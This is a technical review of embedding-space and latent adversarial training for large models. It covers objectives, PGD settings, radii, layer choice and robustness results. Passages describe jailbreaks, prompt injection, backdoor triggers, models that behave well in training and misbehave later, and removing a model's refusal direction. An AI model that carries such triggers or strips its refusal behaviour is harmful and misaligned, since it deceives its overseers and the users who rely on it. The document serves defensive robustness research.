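# Adversarial training on embeddings when fine-tuning large pretrained models: methods, cost in clean accuracy, and robustness to unseen attacks

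## What is perturbed, and what the defence is meant to stop

Embedding-space adversarial training fine-tunes a neural network to withstand attacks. At each training step, an optimiser searches for the small shift in the vectors representing the input that does the most harm. The weight update then pushes the network towards the right answer despite the shift. Researchers call the procedure latent adversarial training (LAT) when it shifts vectors deeper in the network. Developers have applied both methods to text classifiers, models that combine images and text, and chat models, mostly in the hope that training against shifted vectors will also help the models resist attacks made of real text.

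### The vectors inside a model

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of one. A table holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token. Image models cut a picture into patches and compute a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at any later layer is called a hidden activation. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the token's vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applies its perturbations there.

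Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text or images, typically by having it predict the next token, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They usually apply adversarial training during fine-tuning, because running an attack at every step of pretraining would multiply an already very large amount of computation. Even fine-tuning takes a lot of memory if it changes every weight, so many teams use low-rank adapters (LoRA). These freeze each large weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

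### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model that handled the original correctly gets it wrong. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) still defines it in essentially this way.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses mostly arithmetic to explain why a slight change to the input can be enough to change a model's output. If a unit multiplies its $n$ inputs by weights of average size $m$ and adds up the results, an attacker can shift the sum by $\epsilon m n$ by moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The shift in the sum grows with $n$, even though no single input moves by more than $\epsilon$. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The vectors inside a language model often have thousands of coordinates, so the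 same effect could be large there.

The standard statement of the defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Split the network into a lower part $f$, with weights $\theta_1$, and an upper part $g$, with weights $\theta_2$, so that the output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$. Let $y$ be the right answer and $L$ the loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. With the perturbation $\delta$ on the input, the objective is

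$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The maximisation is the inner loop, which searches for the most harmful perturbation within radius $\epsilon$ under some norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, commonly $\ell_2$ (the ordinary length of the vector) or $\ell_\infty$ (its largest coordinate in absolute value). The minimisation is the outer loop, which is normal training on the perturbed examples. In practice, gradient steps solve the inner loop only approximately.

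LAT moves one symbol:

$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Now $f$ processes the clean input, and the perturbation is applied to $f$'s output. If $f$ is only the table lookup that turns tokens into embeddings, this is embedding-space adversarial training. If $f$ also includes the first few layers, it is LAT in the narrower sense.

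Both formulas describe an untargeted perturbation, which pushes the model away from the right answer and towards any other output. A targeted perturbation pushes it towards a particular bad output. Targeted perturbations suit chat models well, because the developer often knows which answers the model should never give.

Mądry and colleagues point out that a small worst-case loss under this objective guarantees a small loss for every perturbation in the allowed set. The guarantee holds only if the inner loop found the maximum, and their evidence that gradient methods come close is experimental. It also doesn't cover perturbations outside the set. This is tolerable for images, since a ball of slightly altered pictures is roughly what an attacker can produce. For text, the allowed set differs from what an attacker can produce.

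### Why text pushes practitioners to embeddings

Pixel values can be changed slightly, which isn't possible with discrete tokens. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) note in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that words are usually encoded as long vectors with a single one and zeros everywhere else, and that such vectors don't allow infinitesimal changes. Word embeddings are real-valued vectors, so a gradient step can move them by any amount.

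Searching over real text for attacks is slow because there are so many candidates. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who may append 20 tokens to a prompt has about $10^{90}$ suffixes to choose from. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used discrete attack, uses gradients to narrow the search but still needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to build one attack, according to Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout. Xhonneux and colleagues counted forward and backward passes for their own embedding-space method and for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed about 128 times as many passes for a single adversarial example and 299 times as many for the whole training run.

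In their version, every token gets its own perturbation. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the model receives $E(v_i)+\delta_i$, with each $\delta_i$ inside its own ball of radius $\epsilon$, and the number of tokens stays the same. A suffix attack leaves the original tokens unchanged and adds new ones, whose embeddings can be any in the embedding table. So resistance to perturbations inside the balls doesn't logically imply resistance to suffixes, and only experiments can show whether it carries over.

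### What the perturbation stands in for

Someone who uses a chat model through a website can enter text but cannot change the model's embeddings directly. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can, and researchers have used embedding attacks to break the safety training of open models, but this is not the usual case. Miyato and colleagues reasoned that the perturbed embedding matches no word and that the adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer, so their training was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary" and served only to improve the classifier.

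Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers with access to the hidden activations from their threat model. They still perturb activations because developers cannot list in advance all the inputs that will cause trouble, and because a bad behaviour may be easier to trigger by perturbing activations than by finding an input that causes it. Many of the perturbed states correspond to no possible input. They think this may help the method cover failures that nobody searched for. However, training effort may also be spent on states that never occur.

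The perturbation may therefore be a proxy for several rather different things:

- In word substitution, an attacker swaps words for near-synonyms until a classifier changes its label, although a human reader would see the same meaning.
- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, by means such as a role-play, a rare language or a string of gibberish.
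- Prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or document, so that a model working for one person carries out the wishes of another.
- A hidden trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a phrase or image feature that switches on bad behaviour which someone planted through the training data.
- Later harmful fine-tuning means that someone trains the finished model a little further, and undoes its safety training on purpose or by accident.

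One proxy may not work for all five. Word substitution seems to fit the mathematics best, because a synonym's embedding is often fairly close to the original word's. Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights, and the input may be ordinary. Casper and colleagues name hidden triggers and jailbreaks among their targets, while Xhonneux and colleagues target suffix attacks and jailbreaks. Neither group names prompt injection as a target, so any claim of protection against it needs a separate test.

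### Image defences that perturb pixels

Some work on vision-language models sounds like embedding-space adversarial training and isn't. FARE, the method that Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced, has "embeddings" in its full name. It fine-tunes the image encoder of CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions into one shared vector space. For an image $x$, with $\phi_{\text{org}}$ the original encoder and $\phi$ the one in training, its loss is

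$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The attack changes the image's pixels, turning $x$ into $z$, and does not alter the embedding directly. "Embedding" here means the encoder's final output, not the vector that enters its first layer. FARE measures the damage as the distance between the attacked image's embedding and the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same attack and distance, and adds a limit on how far the embeddings of clean images may drift.

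An attacker who posts a doctored picture online controls its pixels, so FARE trains against the actual threat, up to the chosen radius. Embedding-space training shifts vectors, while an attacker writes text, so robustness to those shifts may not carry over to real attacks. Good results for FARE are therefore weak evidence for the embedding-space method. Readers can tell the two apart by whether $\delta$ (or $z$) appears inside the encoder's brackets in the formula, as in FARE, or outside them.

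### Clean performance, robustness and the frontier between them

Clean performance is how well a model does on unattacked inputs. For a classifier this means accuracy, and for a chat model it means usefulness on normal requests, or utility. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under attack, and it means little without the name of the attack and the radius. Against the same strong attack method, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs). For chat models the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants. The ASR is less precise when there are few attempts. Xhonneux and colleagues used 40 harmful requests from a standard test set because the attacks take a lot of compute, so a single request changes their ASR by 2.5 percentage points.

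Since greater robustness often lowers clean performance, two models can't be ranked on either measure alone. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto frontier. Schlarmann and colleagues' results for LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP's encoder, provide an example. The scores are averages over captioning and question-answering tasks. TeCoA is an earlier pixel-space method that needs labelled images. The number after each method is the training radius in steps of 1/255 of a pixel's range.

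| Image encoder | Clean score | Score under attack at radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 61.6 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 71.1 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 55.2 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4 | 65.0 | 26.3 |

FARE beats TeCoA at the same radius in both columns, so neither TeCoA encoder is on the frontier. The other three encoders are on it, and the choice among them depends on how concerned one is about attacks. A single training run gives one point on such a chart, so Casper and colleagues ran each method at several radii and scored many checkpoints before comparing frontiers.

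### Where the method came from

Researchers first used adversarial training at least as much to improve ordinary accuracy as to stop attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Its error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked images and, in one comparison, from 0.94% to 0.84% on clean ones. They also tried perturbing hidden layers, where an earlier experiment by Szegedy and colleagues had found the largest benefit. They saw that a network with unbounded activations can make them so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters.

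Miyato and colleagues faced the same problem with word embeddings and prevented it by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. Their best variant for film reviews cut the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. It penalises any change in the model's output, so it can also learn from unlabelled text. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017) perturbed the hidden layers of image models. They stored the gradients from the previous batch of images and used their signs to perturb the activations of the current one, which saves the extra pass. They wanted better accuracy on clean test images and describe the gain in robustness as a by-product. These results are a large part of why people expect perturbing vectors to do little harm to clean accuracy, but they come from small models trained with small attacks.

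The safety argument developed separately, on AI alignment forums. *Relaxed Adversarial Training for Inner Alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops Paul Christiano's idea about models that behave well in training and badly later. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody was known to have factored. No adversary can write that input during training, but somebody might publish the factors later. The proposed solution is to relax the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe such a situation (a "pseudo-input") and the model's likely behaviour in it. Christiano also suggested letting the adversary alter the model's activations, according to *low vs high stakes alignment*, a reader's notes on the subject.

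Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned that suggestion into a procedure. An adversary called the Surgeon edits the activations of the model being trained, the Agent, to make it perform badly, and training then teaches the Agent to perform well despite the edits. The Surgeon doesn't have to factor anything, only to find the change in activations that the factors would have caused. Jermyn thought the method had to start early because it could not fix a model that had already learned robust deception. Later work instead mostly applies LAT during fine-tuning, after pretraining.

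Jermyn also worried that the Surgeon would win too easily. If the aim is a model that never writes "kill", a strong enough push on the last layer will always produce the word, and the Agent learns nothing from losing. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon away from the final layers, let it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each edit. A commenter under the post objected that if the switch is one activation that must become very large, small edits will never flip it. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the edits instead, so that the Surgeon could make one big change or many small ones.

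## Computing the perturbation: direction, radius and number of steps

The inner loop runs for every training batch, so it has to find a harmful perturbation quickly. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few steps, each in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and projects the perturbation back to the radius whenever it goes past it. The developer chooses the norm, the radius, the step size and the number of steps.

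### The steps of the search

Let $X$ hold the embeddings of the input, one row per token, and let $\delta$ be a perturbation of the same shape. For an untargeted attack with radius $\epsilon$ and step size $\alpha$, the loop runs as follows.

1. Set $\delta_0$ to zero, or to random values inside the allowed ball.
2. Run the model on $X+\delta_t$ and compute $g_t=\nabla_\delta L(X+\delta_t,\,y)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The weights stay fixed.
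3. Take a step uphill. A normalised step is $\delta' = \delta_t + \alpha\, g_t/\|g_t\|_2$, and a signed step is $\delta' = \delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$.
4. Project back onto the ball: $\delta_{t+1} = \delta'\cdot\min\!\big(1,\ \epsilon/\|\delta'\|_2\big)$.
5. Go back to line 2 until the loop has taken $K$ steps, then pass the result to the outer loop, which treats it as a constant.

For a targeted attack, $L$ is the loss on the bad answer, and line 3 steps downhill instead.

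Suppose the gradient for one token is $(3, 4)$ and the step length is 0.05. The gradient has length 5, so the normalised step is $0.05\times(3/5,\ 4/5) = (0.03,\ 0.04)$. To first order, the loss rises by the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation, $3\times0.03+4\times0.04=0.25$, which is the largest increase possible for a perturbation of that length. A second step along the same gradient would bring the perturbation to $(0.06,\ 0.08)$, which has length 0.1. If the radius is 0.08, the projection shortens it to $(0.048,\ 0.064)$.

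Random noise changes the loss far less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/64 of its length along the gradient, so it would change the loss by about 0.004, and would lower it as often as raise it. Miyato and colleagues tested random perturbations in place of adversarial ones on film reviews, and every adversarial variant beat every random variant.

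Xhonneux and colleagues use the signed step, which moves every coordinate by the same amount. If the gradient's coordinates roughly follow a bell curve, a signed step raises the loss about 80% as much as a normalised step of equal length. However, the step size is the change in each coordinate for a signed step and the total length for a normalised one. Moving each of 4,096 coordinates by 0.0001 makes a step of length 0.0064, which is 64 times the nominal step size.

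Dropout switches off random units during training, so each pass of the inner loop runs a slightly different network and the steps no longer build on each other. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a method for fine-tuning text classifiers that also uses the inner loop's gradients to update the weights, keeps the same units switched off through all the steps on a batch. With the 2019 text model RoBERTa, this raised scores on three language-understanding tasks by 0.5 to 1.8 points.

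### Which tokens move, and how they share the radius

In chat training, the perturbation covers only the prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that the attacker optimises for a harmful answer, while the model is trained to refuse. A shift computed for the fifth word of the harmful answer would therefore have no counterpart in the refusal.

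Ordinary text has no such division. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text and perturbed every token except the special one. Elimadi applied the perturbation after the embedding table lookup and before the model adds position information.

The norm limit can apply to each token or to the whole input. Xhonneux et al. and Elimadi limit each token's shift separately, while Miyato et al. and Zhu et al. limit the combined length of all the shifts. With 100 tokens, a radius of 0.1 per token allows a combined length of $\sqrt{100}\times0.1=1.0$. A limit of 1.0 on the whole input allows the same even spread, but it also allows the search to shift a single token ten times as far and leave the rest unchanged. The commenter on Jermyn's post asked for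 this freedom. The drawback is that a fixed total leaves less for each token as the text gets longer.

### What the radius does in a linear model

A linear classifier shows exactly what a given radius demands. It computes the score $w\cdot x$ from an embedding $x$ and predicts the label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from the sign. Its margin on an example is $y\,(w\cdot x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation changes the margin by $y\,(w\cdot\delta)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this can't be lower than $-\epsilon\|w\|_2$, and $\delta=-\epsilon\,y\,w/\|w\|_2$ reaches that value. So

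$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\; y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \epsilon\,\|w\|_2 .$$

The worst-case margin is the clean margin minus the radius times the weight norm. With weights $(3, 4)$, an embedding $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the label $+1$, the clean margin is $0.6+0.4=1.0$ and the weight norm is 5. The worst-case margin is therefore 0.5 at radius 0.1, zero at 0.2 and $-0.5$ at 0.3. The embedding lies $1.0/5=0.2$ from the decision boundary, so a perturbation of any larger radius can cross it.

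At a small radius, the extra term acts as a regulariser. Among classifiers that fit the data about equally well, it favours those whose score changes least when the embedding moves. Something similar holds for a deep network, where to first order

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_2 ,$$

so that training penalises a steep loss around each example.

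A large radius conflicts with fitting the clean data. Suppose a second example, with the label $-1$, is at $(-0.04, -0.22)$. Its score is $-1.0$, so the classifier gets both examples right. The two embeddings are 0.4 apart, so at radius 0.3 their balls overlap, and their midpoint, $(0.08, -0.06)$, belongs to both. No classifier can give that point both labels. If these are the only two examples, a linear classifier minimizes the worst-case logistic loss at this radius by setting its weights to zero, which means it no longer tells them apart.

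Words with opposite meanings can have nearby embeddings. In Miyato and colleagues' baseline model, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because the two words fit the same sentences. If the perturbation radius were large enough to reach from one to the other, adversarial training would push a sentiment classifier to ignore the difference, unless it also moved the two embeddings apart.

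Xhonneux and colleagues looked for this trade-off in Gemma, a chat model with 2 billion parameters, by training seven versions with radii between 0.00125 and 0.3 and varying one other setting. The models ranged from very robust but useless to less robust but slightly more capable than the original. According to the main text, larger radii made the models more robust and less useful. An appendix reports the opposite, with the score on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, rising from 0 to about 0.39 as the radius grows from 0.0125 to 0.1. The main text matches the linear case, so the appendix probably has the direction reversed.

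### Growing the embeddings to escape the radius

So far the embeddings have been fixed, but training can change them too. If it multiplies both embeddings in the example by 10 and divides the weights by 10, the clean margins stay at 1.0, but the weight norm falls from 5 to 0.5. The worst-case margin at radius 0.3 then rises from $-0.5$ to 0.85. This larger margin doesn't make the classifier any harder to fool by swapping words, because its predictions on every real text are unchanged.

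The normalisation that Miyato and colleagues used closes off this escape. It replaces the embedding $v_k$ of each word with

$$\bar v_k=\frac{v_k-\mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}},\qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,\big(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2,$$

where $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training examples and the operations apply to each coordinate separately. Multiplying all the embeddings by 10 then has no effect, because the division cancels it.

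Freezing the embedding table also prevents the model from weakening the perturbation by enlarging its embeddings. The table is already frozen when only low-rank adapters on the model's linear layers are trained, as in the work of Xhonneux and colleagues. Elimadi trains all the weights and instead sets the radius to a fraction of the mean embedding norm in the current mini-batch. If the embeddings grow tenfold, so does the radius, and the worst-case margin does not change. Zhu and colleagues train the embedding table and drop the normalisation, so their method lacks this protection, although a short fine-tuning run may not change the embeddings much.

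None of this fully protects LAT, because the adapters can enlarge the activations at a later layer even when the embedding table is frozen. A perturbation of fixed radius at that layer would then have less and less effect. A simple precaution is to log the mean norm of the perturbed activations during training.

The overall size of the embeddings matters, but so does how unevenly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified attention model and derives an upper bound on its error under attacks on the input. The bound falls as the embedding-space radius used in training grows. It is also lower when the embedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches each direction, are neither very large nor very small. The paper therefore proposes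 adding the variance of the singular values to the training loss. The result is a reason to expect that training on embeddings helps against attacks on the input, but a developer can't use it to choose a radius, because the bound can fall without the actual error falling.

### Published settings

Radii in the literature range from 0.05 to ten million. Two papers from 2026 use LAT as a ready-made component. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) compares it with a new defence against jailbreaks, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) uses it to stop models from repeating private data. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) perturbs embeddings without using a radius.

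| Work | Perturbed vectors | Radius ($\ell_2$ where it applies) | Steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | Normalised embeddings, whole text | 5.0 | 1 | Equal to the radius |
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embeddings, each token | 0.05 to 0.1 of the mean embedding size | 10 | 0.001 or 0.0001 |
| Assogba and colleagues | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | 16 | 0.001 |
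| Duddu and He | Four layers, from about 20% to 90% of the depth | 2.0 | 8 | 0.001 |
| Hu and colleagues | Embeddings | None (set to $10^7$) | 20 or 40 | 0.1 |

The ratios between these radii do not measure relative attack strength. Assogba and colleagues' 6.0 is three times Duddu and He's 2.0 and 60 times Xhonneux and colleagues' 0.1, but 6.0 and 2.0 are absolute lengths, while Xhonneux and colleagues' figures are fractions of the embedding size. Xhonneux and colleagues' figures are also uncertain, because their text gives 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, while their table of settings gives 0.3 under one of their two training methods. Miyato and colleagues' 5.0 covers a whole film review. Their normalised embeddings have 256 coordinates with a variance of about 1, and the average review has 239 words, so the full input vector has a length of roughly $\sqrt{256\times239}\approx247$. A radius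 of 5.0 is about 2% of that.

The appropriate radius also depends on the layer. Vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth, so a radius of 6.0 could be a large shift at the embedding layer and a mild one at layer 24. Sheshadri and colleagues set a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer and chose its size by trying several values.

A stated radius may also have no effect because the perturbation never reaches it. Assogba et al. and Duddu and He both list an inner learning rate of 0.001. If that means signed steps in a model 4,096 coordinates wide, each step moves a token by at most 0.064. If the search also starts at zero and the limit applies to each token, sixteen steps cover about 1.0 and eight steps about 0.5, well inside radii of 6.0 and 2.0. Normalised steps would cover even less. The step size and number of steps would then set the strength of the attack.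 Anyone copying these settings should check how large the perturbations actually get.

Hu and colleagues deliberately rely on the step count because it leaves one less setting to tune. Their step size is 100 to 1,000 times that of Xhonneux and colleagues. If they use the same signed step, 20 steps can move a coordinate by up to 2.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.001 for ten of Xhonneux and colleagues' steps. Perturbations of that size may move an embedding very far from that of any real token, and the linear example suggests they should ruin the model. But Hu and colleagues train on harmful requests, which the model should refuse however the attacker words them. They treat a prompt as a possible trigger for a harmful answer, so the perturbation doesn't have to preserve its meaning. The balls around two harmful prompts can overlap without conflict because both prompts call for a refusal, but overlap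 with harmless prompts does cause a conflict, so the training objective needs a separate term to protect harmless prompts.

### One step or ten

Every inner step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the number of steps largely determines how much compute training takes. Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether a single step is enough. They trained Gemma with CAPO, a version of their method that compares safe and harmful answers, using one step as long as the radius. They also trained it with the same loss and no attack. The table compares these runs with their standard ten-step run. All figures are changes from the original model in percentage points, and the ARC tests consist of school science questions.

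| Inner steps | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | GCG attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 | −2.5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 | −62.5 |
| 10 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 | −52.5 |

Training with a one-step attack gave the whole benefit against GCG, while training without any attack gave almost none. The one-step model looks even more robust than the ten-step model, but the gap is only three successful attacks versus seven on 40 test requests. The one-step model also did somewhat worse on all three ability tests. Both differences could arise because a single full-length step always reaches the edge of the perturbation ball, while ten short steps might not, so the one-step attack may have been stronger.

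This result is preliminary, as Xhonneux and colleagues say, and covers only one small model from 2024 and one type of attack. It makes one-step training a sensible first try when compute is limited, but it doesn't establish that the one-step model would resist a longer search over embeddings.

### Signs of a badly set inner loop

If the inner loop is too weak, the loss on perturbed inputs barely exceeds the loss on clean ones, and training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning with several times the compute. A much longer attack can reveal whether the loop missed worse perturbations. Zhu and colleagues ran PGD for 2,000 steps on their finished models, after first checking that 100 random starts led to almost the same loss, which suggests that the attack was finding the true maximum.

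In Zhu and colleagues' results on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, standard PGD training made the model about 20 times more sensitive to the kind of perturbation it was meant to withstand. The median worst-case rise in loss was 0.0128 after PGD training, compared with 0.0006 after ordinary fine-tuning. On the two other tasks, PGD training reduced the rise. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Qin and colleagues that PGD training with few steps can leave the loss surface sharply curved around the inputs, which a stronger attack can exploit.

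If the inner loop is too strong, the loss on perturbed inputs stops falling or clean performance suffers. The damage to clean performance is easy to miss on an undemanding test. Elimadi trained six adversarial versions of GPT-2 Small and one standard version, and all seven were over 99% accurate at choosing which of two names completes a sentence. In a second task, the model has to predict that a period ends later than it began, and its score is the probability it gives to later years minus the probability it gives to the others. This score fell steadily as the models became more robust. The table shows five of the seven models. The adversarial weight is the share of the training loss that comes from perturbed inputs, and losses are in nats (natural-log units).

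| Radius (fraction of mean embedding norm) | Adversarial weight | Extra loss under a ten-step attack | Gap between one-step and ten-step attack | Score on the years task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1.642 | 0.907 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 0.153 | 0.609 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.087 | 0.559 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 0.079 | 0.554 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.041 | 0.442 |

Doubling the radius at the lower weight had almost the same effect as raising the weight at the smaller radius. A developer who finds the inner loop too strong can therefore reduce either the radius or the weight.

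The fourth column checks for overfitting to one step. A model that trains only against single steps from the clean embedding can learn a loss surface on which the gradient at that point doesn't lead to the more harmful perturbations nearby, so a one-step attack fails where a ten-step attack succeeds. Elimadi accepts an adversarially trained model only if the two losses differ by at most 0.10 nats, and four of the six passed. The threshold partly measures robustness, since a model whose loss rises little under any attack will show a small gap. The gap as a share of the extra loss is more informative. Assuming that ten steps raised the loss more than one did, a single step accounted for about 45% of the increase in the standard model and 89% in the most robust one, so the loss surface around the inputs seems to have become more linear.

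A quick test for misleading gradients is to remove the limit on the radius. An attack that can move the embeddings anywhere should succeed. If it fails, the gradients probably no longer point in a useful direction, and low attack success within the radius is then little evidence of robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an unlimited embedding attack broke all their models, including the adversarially trained ones, as it should.

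All these checks must use examples that the model did not train on. When Miyato and colleagues trained a classifier on only the labelled reviews, its loss on perturbed test reviews started to rise again late in training, because the classifier had overfitted even the task of resisting perturbations.

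## Choosing which layers to perturb

A developer can perturb the embeddings, the hidden activations at one later layer, the activations at several layers at once, or a single direction in activation space with a known meaning. Published choices differ a lot, and the best layer seems to depend on the model and the task.

### What changes with depth

In the early layers of a language model, a token's vector mostly describes the token itself. In later layers, it contains more information about the whole text, such as whether a request is harmful. Casper and colleagues expect that perturbing these more abstract vectors makes hidden failures easier to trigger. Perturbations can also create activations that no input produces, because the layers below usually can't output every possible vector.

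Depth also determines which layers can learn to correct the perturbation. Layers below it process the clean input, so they can only learn to produce activations that are harder to push across a decision boundary. A perturbation after layer 30 of 32 leaves two layers to correct it, which is a version of Jermyn's worry about the final layers. Deeper perturbations need less computation, though, because the inner loop only runs the layers above them. With a perturbation after layer 24 of 32, each inner step takes about a quarter of the computation of a full pass.

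Activations also vary in scale from one coordinate to the next. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.1 across a batch and another has 10, a plain $\ell_2$ limit treats moving either by 1 the same, although that is ten standard deviations for the first and a tenth of one for the second. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance. They limited the length of a vector $u$ and added $\sigma_j u_j$ to coordinate $j$, where $\sigma_j$ is the coordinate's standard deviation in the batch, with a minimum value so that nearly constant coordinates could move too. They found no clear difference from the plain limit on images, text classification or text generation, so the plain limit is a reasonable default.

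They also clip every perturbed activation to the range of the clean activations in the batch, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions. They seem to use one range for all coordinates, so a single coordinate with extreme values would loosen the clip for all the others.

### One layer or several

Casper and colleagues chose which layers to perturb by testing different ones. For text classification, they set the radius to a fixed proportion of the activation norm to make layers comparable, and averaged clean and robust scores over three runs. Most early layers did fairly well, and layer 3 of 24 did best. For text generation, they chose layer 4 of 32. They also tried perturbing the queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to move information between tokens, but perturbing the residual stream consistently worked better.

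The sweep measured robustness on the same human-written attacks used as the unseen test in the main experiment. Embedding-space training has no layer to choose, so the comparison probably makes LAT look somewhat better than it is. However, more recent evidence also favours early layers. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tuned the layer and radius of ordinary LAT for three classifiers built from language models, and the best layer was in the first quarter of the network each time.

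| Work | Model | Layers in model | Layers perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | 24 | 3 |
| Casper and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 32 | 4 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 32 | 8, 16, 24 and 30 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 4 |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. After trying different sets, they adopted the heuristic of perturbing four roughly evenly spaced layers. They optimised the four perturbations jointly, with a separate radius for each layer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results for early layers, because Sheshadri and colleagues used perturbations meant to elicit harmful answers, and their models had to refuse.

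Perturbing more layers also makes the attack stronger. The residual stream is a running sum, so a shift at layer 8 is still largely present at layer 16, where the attack adds another. If the layers in between passed the shifts on unchanged, four aligned shifts of length 2 would add up to a shift of length 8. A fair comparison of perturbing one layer with perturbing four would therefore tune the radius separately for each.

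### Removing the refusal direction

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, replace the inner search with a fixed operation. Their method, ReFAT, builds on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. To estimate it at layer $l$, they take the activation $h^{(l)}$ at the last token of the user's message and subtract the average over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones:

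$$r^{(l)}=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmful}}h^{(l)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{harmless}}h^{(l)},\qquad \hat r=\frac{r^{(l)}}{\|r^{(l)}\|_2}.$$

Removing the direction $\hat r$ from an activation $h$ gives $h'=h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)$. If $\hat r=(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $h=(2,\ 1)$, the dot product is 2, so $h'=(2,1)-(1.2,1.6)=(0.8,\ -0.6)$, which has no component along $\hat r$.

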